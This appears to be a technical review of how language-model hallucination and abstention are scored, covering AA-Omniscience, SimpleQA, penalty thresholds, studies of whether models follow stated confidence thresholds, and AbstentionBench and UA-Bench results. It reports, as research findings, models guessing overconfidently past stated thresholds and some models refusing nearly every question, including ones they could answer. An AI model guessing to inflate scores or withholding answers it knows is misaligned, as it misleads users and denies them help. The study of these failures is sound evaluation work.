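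On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, and only two other models, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, scored above zero. Artificial Analysis said when announcing the benchmark that all the other models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. A model that always abstained would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues accept this as a limitation but note that even the most cautious model they tested attempted 42% of the questions.

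Scores have risen a great deal since then. When the rankings still used the 6,000 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led an earlier edition with a score of 33. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions for the current version, from October 2026. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the old ones. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

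The models rank differently depending on the measure. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and based on its net score, it gets about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's figures work out to about 59% right and 5% wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it is outside the top three on net score, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

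Artificial Analysis also includes the benchmark in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, but does not use the net score there. Accuracy makes up 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A model that always abstained would get 5 points from the benchmark, all for its hallucination rate, which is the same total as a model that answered every question and got half of them right.

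This combination can even penalise a right answer. Suppose a model gets 70% of the questions right and 24% wrong, and abstains on 6%. Its hallucination rate is 24/30, or 80%, and the model contributes 7 + 1 = 8 points to the index. If it then correctly answers another 1% of the questions, its hallucination rate rises to 24/29, or 83%, and its contribution falls to about 7.96 points. The net score, by contrast, rises with every additional right answer.

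### SimpleQA and CRAG

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI researchers Wei, Karina and colleagues released in 2024. Its graders sort replies into correct, incorrect and not attempted, but do not take off points for errors. Its summary measure is the F-score, the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions and right answers among attempted questions. If c is the number of right answers, A the number of attempts and N the number of questions, this simplifies to

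F = 2c / (N + A).

If a model attempts one more question with probability p of being right, the F-score's denominator grows by 1 and its numerator grows by 2p on average. This raises the score when p is above F/2, where F is the current score. The threshold is therefore never higher than 0.5, and it is lowest for the weakest models. A model with an F-score of 0.2 gains by answering whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being right.

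Kalai and colleagues note that, contrary to the intent of SimpleQA's designers, developers often report plain accuracy on it instead. They tested two OpenAI models on the benchmark. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. The table applies several scoring rules to these results.

| Scoring rule | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
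|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.0 | 20.6 |
| Right answers among attempts | 43.5 | 21.1 |
| F-score | 23.4 | 20.9 |
| Net score with a penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Net score with a penalty of 3 | −46.4 | −209.8 |

Accuracy is the only one of these rules that favours o4-mini, which made almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. Any penalty above about 0.08 would put GPT-5-mini ahead. But both models score below zero with a penalty of 1, so both would have done better by abstaining on every question. According to Jackson and colleagues, SimpleQA had already suggested an average score with a penalty for errors, and AA-Omniscience adopted this with a penalty of 1.

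CRAG, a benchmark by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), tests systems that look up information before they answer. It gives 1 point for a perfect answer, 0.5 for an acceptable one with minor flaws, 0 for no answer and −1 for a wrong one. A system that can give a perfect answer should be at least 50% sure of it before answering, the same threshold as in AA-Omniscience. If it can give only an acceptable answer, the threshold rises to two thirds because it has less to gain. CRAG also includes questions with false premises, where the right reply is to identify the question as invalid. "I don't know" scores 0 on these questions, so a system earns credit only by detecting the fault.

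### Exams with negative marking

Penalties for wrong answers have a long history in exams for people. Kalai and colleagues mention several, including India's entrance exams, American mathematics competitions and earlier versions of the SAT, a university admissions test in the United States. The threshold for any such exam is

t = (blank − wrong) / (right − wrong),

where each word stands for the marks that the reply earns. The table applies this to four exams.

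| Exam | Options | Right | Blank | Wrong | Threshold | Chance of a lucky guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, before 2016 | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 20% | 20% |
| NEET, for Indian medical schools | 4 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 20% | 25% |
| GATE, for Indian engineering graduates (one-mark questions) | 4 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 | 25% | 25% |
| AMC 12, for American school students | 5 | 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 25% | 20% |

These thresholds are far below the 50% in AA-Omniscience. In the old SAT and GATE, the penalty only cancels the average gain from blind guessing, so a student who can rule out one option should guess. In NEET, even a blind guess gains a quarter of a mark on average. The AMC 12 uses the reward version of the rule, giving a blank a quarter of the marks for a correct answer. It is the only one of the four exams in which a blind guess scores less on average than a blank.

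Exam boards chose penalties this small mainly to stop luck from distorting the ranking of students, which is a narrower purpose than the one Kalai and colleagues have in mind. Because people may act on a model's wrong answer, but not on a student's, there is reason to set a higher threshold for models.

### Stated and unstated penalties

Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold and the penalty into each question's instructions, so that language models are given the marking scheme in advance, as exam candidates are. Most earlier work on penalties applied them only when scoring and left them out of the instructions.

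Their main argument is that no single way of behaving is best when the penalty is unstated. A model that answers whenever it is 50% sure will do well with a penalty of 1 and badly with a penalty of 9, while a more cautious model will do the opposite. Developers would disagree about which penalty was fair. If the instructions state the penalty, one model can be the best at every penalty, because it can adjust how sure it must be before answering.

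Stating the scoring rule also helps separate a model's knowledge from its willingness to guess. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini and o4-mini that only right answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. So o4-mini's earlier lead in accuracy came from guessing more often.

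The main argument against stated penalties is that real users rarely give a confidence threshold. A model could follow stated thresholds perfectly and still guess whenever a user doesn't mention one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that tests with unstated penalties could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be. Expanding an acronym wrongly usually does little harm, but giving the wrong maximum load for a lift could be dangerous. A competent assistant would treat these two cases differently without being told to.

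The AA-Omniscience instructions fall between the two. They tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models also rank a right answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Any penalty above zero fits that ranking, so a model that answers at 10% confidence and one that answers only at 90% or above could both be following it. Only one threshold maximises the AA-Omniscience score, and a developer who has read the paper can train a model to use it.

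Tests that state their penalties show whether a model can adjust its caution when asked, while tests that leave them unstated show how cautious it is by default. A benchmark that used only stated penalties would provide little information about the default behavior, which is what most users get.

### Choosing a threshold

The right penalty for an error depends on how much harm it would do, which varies with the question and the user, so even a stated threshold may seem arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but argue that a somewhat arbitrary or even random threshold still allows objective grading if the model is given the threshold.

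That resolves the complaint about fairness, but it isn't enough for a buyer to choose a model. The table shows estimates of how two of the leading models on AA-Omniscience v1.1 would score with other penalties if their answers stayed the same.

| Penalty | Threshold | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 56 | 57 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 45 | 2 |
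| 9 | 0.9 | 18 | −130 |

Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might use a penalty of 0.5 instead of 1. On these estimates, that would turn Gemini 4 Carbon's lead of eight points over Claude Fable 5.1 into a virtual tie. The choice of penalty therefore matters as much here as any difference between the models. Publishing scores for several penalties would let users pick the one closest to their needs, but they would lose the convenience of a single ranking.

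Some tasks may not need a penalty. Artificial Analysis argues that a model should never make up facts, but that a failed attempt can be useful in other work, such as writing a new software feature. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, propose adding thresholds to established benchmarks, including SWE-bench. Which approach is better depends on what happens to a bad attempt. A faulty program wastes little more than computing time if tests catch it before anyone uses it, but it can do as much harm as a false fact if it goes straight into use.

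Errors in the answer key also limit how high the penalty can be set. Suppose that 18% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, the rate that Scale AI found in Humanity's Last Exam, and that a model knows the true answer to every question. The model matches the key 82% of the time, so it averages 0.64 points with a penalty of 1 and 0.28 with a penalty of 3. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.9, it averages −0.80 and would do better to abstain on every question. A benchmark with that threshold therefore needs an answer key with far fewer than one error in ten.

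## Whether language models respond to a stated penalty for errors

Telling a model the penalty for errors helps only if the model can act on it. According to *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), the model must have the option to abstain and a usable estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and it must answer only if that estimate is higher than the threshold t.

A model can abstain often without responding to the stated penalty. For example, a model that abstains whenever the instructions mention abstaining will look cautious at every threshold, including those at which it should usually answer.

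### A check that needs no access to beliefs

Researchers can check whether a model's decisions at different thresholds are consistent, even though they can't directly observe p, the probability the model assigns to its answer being right. Assume that p doesn't depend on t, the threshold in the instructions. A compliant model then answers exactly when p > t.

If the model answers a question at a threshold t₂, then p > t₂, so p also exceeds any lower threshold t₁ and the model must answer there too. Coverage therefore can't rise as t increases, and the model can't answer a question at one threshold if it declined it at a lower one.

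Checking a model's decision on each question is stricter than checking its coverage. Suppose a model answers questions 1, 2 and 3 at a confidence threshold of 0.5, and questions 3 and 4 at 0.9. Its coverage falls, as it should, but it answers question 4 when it needs to be 90% sure despite declining it when it needs to be only 50% sure.

A model that always abstains passes both checks, so passing them doesn't prove compliance. Failing them is stronger evidence of noncompliance, but it depends on p staying fixed. A model told about a heavy penalty might check its work more carefully and become more confident in its answer.

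### Four frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested their proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using SimpleQA. They told each model that abstaining would earn a fraction t of a point, and that it should abstain if its probability of being right was below t. With one exception, the models abstained more each time t rose.

The table converts the results to the version with penalties, in which always abstaining scores 0. The last two columns give the figures as Moon quotes them.

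| Model | Penalty of 1, unstated | Penalty of 1, stated (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3, stated (t = 0.75) | Penalty of 9, stated (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the penalty of 1 improved every model's score. But at the two higher thresholds, all four models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

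The scores also put an upper limit on the share of answers that were right. With a penalty of 9, a model that gets a share a of its answers right averages a − 9(1 − a) = 10a − 9 points per answer. Gemini 3 Pro's score of −1.50 therefore means that at most 75% of its answers were right, and Claude Opus 4.5's score of −1.01 means at most 80%, although the instructions told both models to answer only if they were at least 90% sure.

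These scores can't show whether the models misjudged their chances or gave the threshold too little weight. Kalai and colleagues interpret them as overconfidence. They also had each model answer twice, compare its answers and abstain if the answers differed. With a stated penalty of 1, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30 and helped the other three models too. So the models could produce evidence about their own reliability that they did not fully use when answering once.

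Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a similar partial response in *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour*. According to Moon's summary, large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, and confidence predicted when they abstained. But GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, which would follow the instruction only if it put its chance of being right below 10% on nearly half the questions. GPT-4o was apparently too cautious at a low threshold, while the four newer models answered too often at high ones. Both results would fit models that adjust their caution in the right direction but by too little.

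### Naming the abstention reply

Moon separated the effect of offering abstention from the effect of the threshold. The main test used 12 checkpoints, saved at different stages of training, from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Half of the 1,000 short-answer questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which includes many obscure facts.

Moon tested the rule from Kalai and colleagues on half of these questions, with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 are larger models from outside the main group.

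| Model | Rule only, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | With extra line, t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

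At t = 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. The 5.5-point drop fails the coverage check.

The checkpoints also failed the check on individual questions. Without the extra line, a checkpoint's decisions across five thresholds were inconsistent on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40.1% for the final version of OLMo 3.

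The average may have stayed flat with the extra line because abstention was already at 93% and had little room to rise. That could not explain the results for Phi-4, which abstained on only 38% of questions at t = 0.5 and 41% at t = 0.9.

With the extra line, the 12 checkpoints' decisions were much more consistent. They could even be compliant if the models gave almost every answer less than a 50% chance of being right. OLMo 3's final version would need to be this unsure about 483 of the 500 questions. When it had to answer those questions, it got 32% right, so its low confidence would be reasonable on average. But a good confidence estimate would be higher for the questions it knew, and the model could then answer more of them at lower thresholds.

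Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the value of t did. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%. An instruction to say "I don't know" if unsure, with no threshold, led to 55% abstention.

Moon's paper is a single-author preprint that covers models with up to 32 billion parameters. Moon reports fixing the hypotheses and tests in advance but did not register them publicly. An outside timestamp shows only that the plan existed before the replies were graded, not before the models produced them. The 12 checkpoints also share much of their training, so they provide less evidence than 12 unrelated models would.

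The results may not apply to frontier models. Moon gave the final versions of the four small models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revision of SimpleQA. None abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the frontier models in the study by Kalai and colleagues generally did.

### Supplying the probability

A model might not respond to the threshold t because it cannot estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Moon tested this on 50 questions by giving the model its own earlier answer, a probability c that the answer was correct, and the threshold. The model then had to either give the answer or abstain.

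If c is 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%, a compliant model should give the answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. If c is 20% or 40%, it should abstain at both thresholds, and if c is 95% it should answer at both. Let D(c) be the fall in the probability of giving the answer when t rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Moon's measure of responsiveness is

E = average of D(60), D(70), D(80), D(85) − average of D(20), D(40), D(95).

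A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores t scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Even a model that switched at the right thresholds could score only 0.22 if it switched gradually, but the checkpoints' switching points were also wrong. The final version of OLMo 3 became more likely to answer than abstain at a stated probability of 55% when t was 0.5, and at 68% when t was 0.9.

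Some models may not have fully relied on the probability supplied in the prompt. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own estimates. When Moon removed the question and answer and described only an abstract quiz, the average score rose to 0.18, so some checkpoints could partly apply the rule when there was no real answer to judge.

Doing better on this test did not carry over to ordinary questions. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the test, but on ordinary questions with the extra line, its abstention rate rose by only 3.4 points between t = 0.5 and t = 0.9.

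### Stating payoffs instead of a threshold

A prompt can also state the points for each outcome and leave the model to work out how confident it must be to answer. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with a prompt that also asks for a confidence score and includes principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Its standard payoffs were 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining.

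They then tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA, multiplying one payoff at a time by 100. The thresholds in the table come from the same formula as for exams with negative marking, and the coverage figures are calculated from the paper's error rates.

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold | Coverage | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 69% | 42% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 45% |
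| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 43% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Never answer | 43% | 29% |

Raising the penalty to 100 moved the threshold from 70% to 99.4%, but coverage hardly changed. In the last row, abstaining earns 40 times as many points as a right answer, so a model would score highest by never answering. GPT-5 mini still answered 43% of the questions.

Zong and colleagues conclude that models respond far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. In Moon's experiment, however, raising the reward for abstaining, t, from 0.5 to 0.9 had almost no effect. Moon suggests that the existence of a reward matters more than its size. Moon also tested a much smaller increase, less than doubling the reward, whereas Zong and colleagues multiplied it by 100.

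Both studies show that models can become much more cautious without following the stated numbers. The frontier models in the study by Kalai and colleagues responded more clearly to t, but also fell short of what the highest thresholds required.

### What a high abstention rate does not show

A model that abstains often may be withholding right answers as well as wrong ones. When Zong and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it abstained on 99.8% of PopQA questions, including 99.4% of those it would have answered correctly.

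The model was asked for a best guess after every abstention, so the answers it withheld could be graded. The score for abstention quality is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. Random abstention scores 0 on average, and perfect abstention scores 1. Llama 3 8B scored 0.006 with the simple instruction. With the full I-CALM prompt, it abstained on only 55% of the questions but scored 0.49.

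A model can score well under one penalty without following the threshold. In Moon's tests, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 averaged 0.33 points at t = 0.75, well above the score for always abstaining, because its usual level of caution happened to suit that threshold. Without the extra line, it abstained on 40% of questions at t = 0.5 and only 37% at t = 0.9.

Moon recommends that evaluators report how often a model abstains, whether its decisions respond to t, and how well it chooses which questions to answer compared with another method at the same coverage.

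### Applying the threshold outside the model

A developer can use a separate program to compare a model's confidence with t if the model doesn't do so itself. Moon told each model to answer every question, then asked it in a new conversation whether its answer was correct. The confidence score was the probability the model assigned to "true", known as P(True). Moon used questions with known answers to convert these scores into more accurate probabilities, and gave the model's answer only if the resulting probability was above t.

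Coverage can't rise with t under this method, because the confidence in each answer stays the same. The table compares this method with the prompt that includes the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints.

| Threshold | Coverage, prompt | Accuracy of answers, prompt | Coverage, external threshold | Accuracy of answers, external threshold | Score gain from external threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
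| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% | 0.06 |

The clear gain at the 0.5 threshold came mostly from answering more questions, because the prompt had made the models far too cautious there. At 0.75, the gain was small enough to be due to chance.

The conversion from scores to probabilities also has to suit the questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, using the external threshold at t = 0.75 led to answers on 29% of questions and did worse than always abstaining. A developer would therefore need labelled questions similar to those users ask. For OLMo 3, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat always abstaining at t = 0.75, but 200 were enough.

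Zong and colleagues compared the I-CALM prompt with an external threshold on stated confidence, using PopQA. At equal coverage, the threshold selected GPT-5 mini's answers slightly better than the prompt did, but the prompt did better for Llama 3 8B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

### Training on different penalties

Training can make models respond more strongly to requests for caution. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model with five different rewards for abstaining: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeded the reward for abstaining. The prompts left out these numbers and described how cautious to be in words, from "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

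Ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes replies more likely when they earn high rewards, can fail on this task. Suppose a model gets 20% of its problems right and abstaining earns 0.4. Abstaining on everything earns twice the average reward of answering everything, so training pushes the model towards abstention. Once it almost always abstains, it makes too few attempts to learn which problems it can solve. In one experiment, a small model ended up abstaining on every training problem.

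Arora and colleagues avoided this by changing what the training maximises. For each problem, let S be the probability of a right answer, W the probability of a wrong one and c the reward for abstaining. Their method maximises

(1 − c) · log S + c · log(1 − W).

If the model almost never gives a right answer, S approaches zero and log S falls without limit. Always abstaining therefore scores very badly, so training strongly pushes the model to attempt problems. The second term rewards it for avoiding wrong answers, whether by solving the problem or by abstaining. With c = 0.4, the same small model that had collapsed under ordinary training solved 21% of the training problems and abstained on 58%.

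On AIME, an American mathematics competition, a larger 4-billion-parameter model answered 79.1% of problems incorrectly under the boldest instruction and 8.9% under the most cautious one. Its share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. More cautious instructions also led to more abstention on AbstentionBench, which covers many subjects besides the mathematics used in training.

But even this model answered too often at its highest threshold, where a reward of 0.8 is equivalent to a penalty of 4. Under the boldest instruction, 79.1% of answers were wrong, so at most 20.9% were right. Under the most cautious one, at most 17.8% were right and 8.9% were wrong. The cautious score is therefore at most 0.178 − 4 × 0.089, or about −0.18, compared with 0 for always abstaining. Without the change in behaviour, the score would have been about −3.

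Arora and colleagues tested only the five instructions used in training, so their results don't show whether the model could follow a new threshold. Moon tested this by training the final version of OLMo 3 on numerical thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5. At 0.3, a threshold it had not seen in training, it should have answered at least as many, but it answered only 17%. A version trained on four thresholds did better, answering 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75.

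The behavior of both versions still depended heavily on the prompt's wording. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, both versions answered over 90% of questions at a threshold of 0.75.

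## How abstention is detected, and how models do on unanswerable questions

Moon's tests instructed the models to write "I abstain" when they abstained, so a program could search the replies for that phrase. Without such an instruction, a model can decline in many ways, and evaluators need a rule for deciding which replies count as abstentions. The rules in use can give opposite labels to the same reply.

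### From free text to a label

Several early benchmarks, including SelfAware, detected abstentions using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. They counted a reply as an abstention if its embedding was close enough to that of a typical admission of ignorance. This works for "I'm not sure", but it can miss the many abstentions that express no uncertainty. For example, if someone asks whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds, the reply "Leopards don't have wings" is an abstention under AbstentionBench's rules.

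Kirichenko and colleagues used a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to detect abstentions. This judge receives the question, the reply, any reference answers and the benchmark's label for whether a model should abstain, and outputs "yes" or "no". It is instructed to count a reply as an abstention if the reply admits ignorance, asks for clarification, objects to the question or gives an answer for each possible meaning. An approximate answer also counts if it comes with a warning that it may be out of date.

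UA-Bench uses a fixed format instead. The model must put one final decision in a marked box, and a program checks the box for "Data Uncertain" or "Model Uncertain". It treats "I don't know" as "Model Uncertain" and anything else as an answer. Ren and colleagues inspected 100 outputs and found that the program read every uncertainty label correctly.

The two methods give different results for replies that hedge and then answer. For example, the dog owner's question about prednisone gives the dose as 5 mg per kilogram but leaves out the dog's weight. A model replies: "The dose depends on your dog's weight, which you haven't mentioned. Assuming she weighs 20 kg, give her 100 mg."

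| Method | Text that decides the label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench judge | The whole reply | Probably an abstention, because it points out the missing weight |
| AbstentionBench judge, if the caveat is only in the model's hidden reasoning | "Give her 100 mg" | An answer |
| UA-Bench, with "100 mg" in the box | "100 mg" | An answer |
| UA-Bench, with "Data Uncertain" in the box | "Data Uncertain" | An abstention for the right reason |

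When Kirichenko and colleagues labelled replies by hand, they could also choose "partial abstention", which fits this reply best. A careful owner learns from it that the dog's weight matters, but a hurried owner of a 5 kg dog might give four times the prescribed dose.

A fixed format makes labelling more reliable, but it also presents abstention as an option. Moon found that naming the abstention reply could raise abstention from 20% to 91%. UA-Bench therefore tests whether a model chooses the right option from a list, not whether it would mention a missing detail unprompted.

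Mixing the two methods can distort a comparison. On AbstentionBench, Arora and colleagues searched their trained model's replies for an exact "I don't know", but used the AbstentionBench judge on replies from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The reply about the dog would probably count as an abstention only if it came from the Qwen model.

### The accuracy of the judge

Kirichenko and colleagues labelled 300 replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, used half of them to refine the judge, and tested it on the other 150. The judge agreed with the human labels 88% of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points because the test set was small. It caught 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the replies it flagged were abstentions. GPT-4o was about as accurate overall when used as the judge, but it was stricter. It caught 77% of the abstentions, and 96% of the replies it flagged were abstentions.

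Showing the judge the benchmark's label could bias it. The judge may count a borderline reply as an abstention when the label is that the model should abstain, and may overlook a hedge when the question is labeled answerable. Both errors would make the model look better. The judge is told that the labels can be wrong, which may reduce this bias but is unlikely to remove it.

Using several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because judges that make the same mistakes will agree with each other more often than they agree with people. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) reports that three language models agreed on 92.3% of decisions about abstention, while agreement with human annotations was 84%.

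### Precision, recall and F1

Once every reply has a label, an evaluator can summarise the results with three measures. Let U be the number of unanswerable questions, A the number of questions on which the model abstains, and C the number of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. Then

precision = C / A

recall = C / U

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2C / (A + U).

Precision is the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The table applies these measures to three invented systems on a test with 45 unanswerable and 55 answerable questions.

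| System | Abstentions on unanswerable | Abstentions on answerable | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely abstains | 20 | 1 | 95% | 44% | 61% |
| Selective | 35 | 10 | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Always abstains | 45 | 55 | 45% | 100% | 62% |

The system that never answers has the highest recall. The selective system has the highest F1, but constant abstention still scores slightly higher than the system that rarely abstains and is nearly always right when it does. If a share u of the questions is unanswerable, always abstaining gives an F1 of 2u / (1 + u). Arora and colleagues used a sample of AbstentionBench in which 3,678 of 8,220 prompts were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would have an F1 of 62%.

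None of these measures shows whether the model answers the answerable questions correctly, so evaluators also need to report accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because precision was close to 1 for most models on most of their datasets. This focus is reasonable for models that rarely abstain on answerable questions, but not for models prompted or trained to be cautious.

### Results on AbstentionBench

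AbstentionBench tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions. The table shows average accuracy and recall for nine of the models. DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1 are reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek R1 Distill is a further-trained version of Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5 32B.

| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
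|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 80% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B (reasoning) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (reasoning) | 80% | 43% |

Model size had almost no effect on recall. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 50 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its recall was only two points higher. Recall varied far more with the type of question. It was almost perfect on a set of BIG-Bench questions with unknown answers, and close to zero on MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical questions that Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable by deleting all the information about the patient.

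Reasoning training affected recall much more than model size did. Recall fell by 20 points from Llama 3.3 to DeepSeek R1 Distill and by 28 points from Qwen2.5 to s1.1. The average fall of 24 points matches the "24%" that Kirichenko and colleagues report. The relative falls were 30% and 39%.

Letting s1.1 reason for longer made its answers more accurate, but its abstention recall stayed flat or fell. The results for OpenAI's o1 were less clear. On science questions with the context removed, its recall was 63% at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

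These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their exact scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Newer tests suggest that the problem persists. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a group of open and closed models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of underspecified questions.

### Results on UA-Bench

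Ren and colleagues tested 18 models on UA-Bench and calculated a separate F1 score for each uncertainty label. For data uncertainty, let r be the share of unanswerable questions that the model labels "Data Uncertain", and f the share of its failures on answerable questions to which it wrongly gives the same label. They weight the two groups equally, whatever their sizes, and the score simplifies to

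F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f).

A program that always outputs "Data Uncertain" would have r = f = 1 and score 66.7%. The formula for model uncertainty is the same with the groups swapped. The last two rows of the table come from these formulas.

| Model | Data uncertainty, knowledge | Model uncertainty, knowledge | Data uncertainty, reasoning | Model uncertainty, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.2 | 66.6 | 82.3 | 80.6 |
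| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.0 | 55.2 | 76.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 73.1 | 65.0 | 62.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.2 | 53.2 | 70.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 67.9 | 40.5 | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Always "Data Uncertain" | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Random choice of the two labels | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for data uncertainty on knowledge questions, only about five points above the score for always giving that label. Half of the 18 models scored below 66.7 for data uncertainty on the reasoning questions. Gemini's 29.0 for model uncertainty implies that it correctly labelled only between 17% and 24% of its failures on knowledge questions. In the other cases it gave a wrong answer or attributed the failure to the question.

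The thinking version of Qwen3-235B scored 0.0, meaning it labeled none of its failures on reasoning problems "Model Uncertain". The version without thinking did so for at least 74%. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning models come to expect every problem to have a solution, and so attribute their failures to the question. But a model with that expectation should be less likely to call a problem unsolvable. The expectation fits better with a model that keeps giving wrong answers.

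Thinking lowered the model-uncertainty score on reasoning problems for all five sizes of Qwen3 tested. On knowledge questions, it raised the score for three sizes and lowered it for two, one of them by less than half a point.

### Different failures, different tests

The model-uncertainty scores are hard to compare across models because UA-Bench counts only the answerable questions that each model gets wrong. A stronger model gets fewer wrong, and those may be the questions where mistakes are hardest to notice.

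Suppose a test has 80 answerable questions that are obviously difficult and 20 that look easy but contain a trap. Two models fall for all 20 traps, and both recognise when an obviously difficult question is beyond them. The weaker model can't solve any of the 80, while the stronger one solves 60.

| Model | Right | "Model Uncertain" | Wrong | Share of failures labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
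| Weaker | 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Stronger | 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The stronger model does at least as well on every question, but appears worse at recognising its limits. If neither model uses "Model Uncertain" on unanswerable questions, their F1 scores are 89% and 67%. Reporting the first three columns for all answerable questions would avoid this problem. An evaluator could also compare two models only on the questions that both fail.

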